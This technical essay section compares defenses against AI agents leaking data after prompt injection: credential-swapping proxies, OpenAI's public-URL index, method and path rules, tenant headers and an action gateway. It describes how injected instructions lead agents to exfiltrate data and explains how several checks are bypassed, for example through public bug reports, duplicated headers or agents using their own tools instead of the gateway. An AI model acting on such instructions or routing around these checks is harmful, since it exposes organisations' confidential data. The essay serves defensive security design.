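NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, can handle the credential outside the sandbox. The agent sends its model requests to a local address, and a router forwards them to the provider. According to NVIDIA's *Inference Routing*, the router removes any Authorization header the agent supplied and uses the operator's credential, so an attacker's key in that header never reaches the provider. But if the agent calls the provider's host directly, only the ordinary network rules apply, so the operator has to keep that host off the list of allowed hosts.

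Products can also have the agent call the provider's host directly with a placeholder credential. In NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing*, OpenShell checks the host, program and path before it supplies the real credential. This keeps the company's key out of the sandbox, but a request can still carry an attacker's key unless the proxy also refuses credentials other than the placeholder.

A credential check covers only the services its proxy was built for. Anthropic's proxy protects uploads to Anthropic's API, but it doesn't stop an agent from uploading data to npm with a stranger's token.

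### Fetching only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's check for exact link addresses applies to any host, with no list of approved sites. The crawler that builds its index of public addresses has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If u is an address and I is the index,

ChatGPT loads u automatically if u ∈ I.

An address with private data added to it is almost certainly missing from the index. Checking against the index allows individual addresses rather than everything on a host, much as a nonce allows an individual script.

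If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT either tries another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the warning shows the information that would be sent, and that the same mechanism covers page visits in the company's Atlas browser and its Deep Research tool. OpenAI says most attacks fail earlier because the model refuses, but it also describes a 2025 attack that worked half the time in testing, so the later check is still needed.

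Johann Rehberger, whose reports had exposed weaknesses in the earlier filter, called the new one "a significant improvement" but not a complete solution. He points out on Embrace The Red that an agent can still reveal information through its choice of public pages to open, which OpenAI also acknowledges in its technical paper.

The amount is easy to estimate. A choice among N indexed pages can carry at most

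log₂ N bits.

With 1,000 pages, each request can carry about 10 bits. A six-digit security code contains about 20 bits, so two requests could carry it. A 3,000-character text would need about 1,500 requests, at a little over 5 bits per character. The check therefore makes stealing documents much harder than stealing a short code.

Rehberger suggests storing each page for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either would limit how often an attacker could reuse a page.

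Small leaks can still matter. Willison (2026) describes an attack that revealed a user's name, home city and employer through links that Claude's web-fetching tool followed on pages it had fetched. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

Rehberger also worried that developers elsewhere in OpenAI might not use the new check. About three months after OpenAI announced the check, PromptArmor reported that Codex had sent the contents of emails to a Google Form. That fits his concern, but PromptArmor's account doesn't show which checks Codex applied.

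OpenAI promises only to stop an agent from quietly leaking data through a URL it fetches. The check isn't meant for uploads, where the data is in the request body and the URL can be ordinary. The credentials in Anthropic's exercise left through an upload.

### Rules for methods and paths

A decrypting proxy can apply rules to uploads as well as downloads. In OpenShell, an operator can limit a host to particular methods, paths and query parameters, and can also name the programs that may use it. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* offers three ready-made levels of access:

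| Level | Methods allowed |
|---|---|
| Read-only | GET, HEAD, OPTIONS |
| Read-write | Those three, plus POST, PUT and PATCH |
| Full | All |

According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, OpenShell's default rules let an agent copy and update code from github.com but not upload changes with Git. A host list would have to allow both or neither.

The query rules could also help with services such as Google Analytics. A Content Security Policy can't require a particular tracking ID, but an OpenShell rule can require a particular value for a query parameter. This would confine the data to one account if the service took the account number only from that parameter.

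Everything then depends on how precisely the operator writes the rules. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* gives an example that lets an agent create issues, which are GitHub's reports of bugs and requests:

```
api.github.com:443:POST:/repos/*/issues
```

The asterisk matches any name in that position, so the rule doesn't limit the agent to the company's own repositories. A rule meant to control the recipient has to name both the owner and the repository.

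If an operator adds only a host and port, with no rules, OpenShell passes the encrypted traffic without reading it, as an ordinary host list would. The default policy treats sentry.io this way for Claude Code. Sentry collects error reports for many customers, so this entry needs the same scrutiny as Google Analytics.

A read-only rule still lets an agent send data out in the address it requests. This may be harmless on a code host, because repository owners normally can't read the server's full logs. But a read-only rule would not have stopped the leaks through Azure's storage logs.

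OpenShell's rules for ordinary web requests have no field for whose credential a request carries. An upload to Anthropic's API uses the same path and method whether it carries the company's credential or an outsider's. Blocking all uploads to that path would work well for a company that doesn't use the upload feature, but a company that needs it also has to check the credential.

### Headers that name the permitted tenants

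Companies faced a similar problem with employees before AI agents. Staff need Outlook or Google Drive for work, but they could use the same hosts to copy files into a personal account. Microsoft explains that blocking host names fails because all customers share the same ones. Google's *Block access to consumer accounts* gives the same reason for not filtering by address.

Microsoft, Google and several other services let the company's proxy declare which tenants it permits. For an upload with an outsider's key, the steps are:

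1. The agent sends the upload, and the company's proxy decrypts it.
2. The proxy removes any tenant header the agent supplied and adds one listing the company's own account.
3. The service uses the key to identify the outsider's account.
4. The service finds that this account isn't on the list and refuses the upload.

If A is the set of permitted accounts, the service requires that

account(c(r)) ∈ A.

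Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes such a header for Claude. The header works with API keys and covers api.anthropic.com. It lets Anthropic's servers compare the key's account with the accounts that the sender's network permits, which they could not do in the Cowork case. An upload from the attacker's own computer carries no such header, so it still works.

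*How to configure custom HTTP headers in Global Secure Access* (Microsoft, 2026) lists similar headers for ChatGPT, GitHub, Slack and Dropbox. A company can therefore use one proxy to restrict accounts on many services, though each service decides what its header covers.

#### When the service makes the check

Microsoft's original version works at sign-in. The proxy adds the header to requests to Microsoft's login hosts, and Microsoft then issues access tokens only for permitted tenants. The proxy therefore has to decrypt only sign-in traffic, not every email and file.

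A token issued somewhere else skips this check. Bley (2024), a product manager at Microsoft, calls the problem "token infiltration" and says a newer feature adds protection when someone uses the data. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* still lists one such case as unsupported, where a user copies a token from a home computer and uses it at work with another company's application, such as Slack.

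This gap is serious for AI agents because hidden instructions can supply a credential in the same way, so the agent never has to sign in. Anthropic's documentation for the government version of Claude describes a stronger arrangement, in which the service checks the tenant against the list on every request as well as at sign-in.

#### Requests without an account

Tenant headers depend on the service knowing whose account a request uses. Google says its header blocks sign-in with other accounts but doesn't necessarily prevent anonymous access. Many Google Forms accept answers from anyone, so the header might not have stopped the leak from Superhuman.

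#### Mistakes in the proxy

A service can't restrict a request that arrives without the header, so the company has to force all of the agent's traffic through the proxy. The proxy must also replace any copy of that header the agent sends. Anthropic warns that if the proxy only adds a second one, ordinary traffic still works but an agent may be able to get past the restriction with its own value.

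Services treat errors in the header differently. Anthropic rejects a request if the header is empty or malformed, so the administrator soon finds out. Google's AI coding assistant skips the check if the header contains no valid domain, according to Google's *Control Network Access to Gemini Code Assist with User Domain Restrictions*. A typing error could therefore turn off Google's restriction without warning.

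### The three hosts again

The company from the earlier example let its agent contact an internal wiki, a public code host and a model vendor's API. The table shows how far each check protects the confidential plans, assuming the company could also build a credential check like Anthropic's for the code host. It includes a case missing from the earlier example, the company's own public repository.

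| Check | Internal wiki | Stranger's repository | Outsider's account at the model API | Company's own public repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host list | Safe | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| Session's own credential | Safe | Stops an outsider's key, but not a public comment from the company's account | Stops the upload | Leaks |
| Address already public | Safe, but pages need confirmation | Stops data in links, not comments | Doesn't cover uploads | Doesn't cover comments |
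| Method and path | Safe | Stops it if the rules name the repositories | Stops it only by blocking all uploads | Leaks if the rules allow writing there |
| Tenant header | Safe | Stops an outsider's account; a comment from the company's account may pass | Stops it if the service checks keys on each request | Leaks |

The host list is enough for the wiki. OpenAI's check would get in the way, because a public crawler can't have seen the wiki's pages, so ChatGPT would treat each address as unverified.

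For the model API, the credential determines who receives the data, so the session check and the tenant header work best. The path matters at least as much as the credential for the code host, because an agent can use the company's own credential to comment on a stranger's project, and a credential check alone would allow that. The company needs a rule that names its repositories, preferably together with a credential check.

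Some systems check the recipient before the agent's software sends any web request. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each action an agent tries to take against rules for recipients, addresses and file locations. On a set of simulated banking tasks with hidden instructions, it blocked all seven actions that served the attacker, though seven are too few to give a reliable success rate. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient, because when recipients must be named in advance, the first message to any new one needs approval.

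The gateway works only if the agent has no other way to act. In tests with two agent programs that still had their own file and web tools, the model used those tools and never used the gateway. A proxy on the only network exit doesn't have this problem, though it has less information about what the user wanted.

### Accounts that outsiders can read

The problem in the last column of the table is the hardest to fix. Suppose the company publishes some of its software in a public repository and lets the agent report bugs there. Hidden instructions lead the agent to paste the confidential plans into a bug report. The host is on the list, the credential is the company's, the path names an approved repository and the tenant is correct, but anyone on the internet can read the plans.

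All these checks can establish where the data is stored. To keep it confidential, the company also has to control who can read it there. Let a be an approved account, folder or repository, and let V(a) be everyone who can read it. The data stays within T, the people the company trusts, only if

V(a) ⊆ T for every approved a that the agent can write to.

This is the same condition that a host list had to meet, applied to a much smaller place. Unlike with a public code host, the company can do something about it here, because it decides who can read its own repositories.

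The company could give an agent that handles confidential plans an account that can write only to private repositories. Agents that work on public software could use a different account and have no access to the plans. If one agent needs both the plans and write access to public repositories, a person can review whatever it tries to publish, although people who see many such requests tend to approve them.

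The agent's account should also lack permission to change who can read a repository or to invite new members. Employees can still make these changes, and if someone makes a private repository public a year later, anyone can read everything the agent wrote there, including text that passed every check when the agent sent it.
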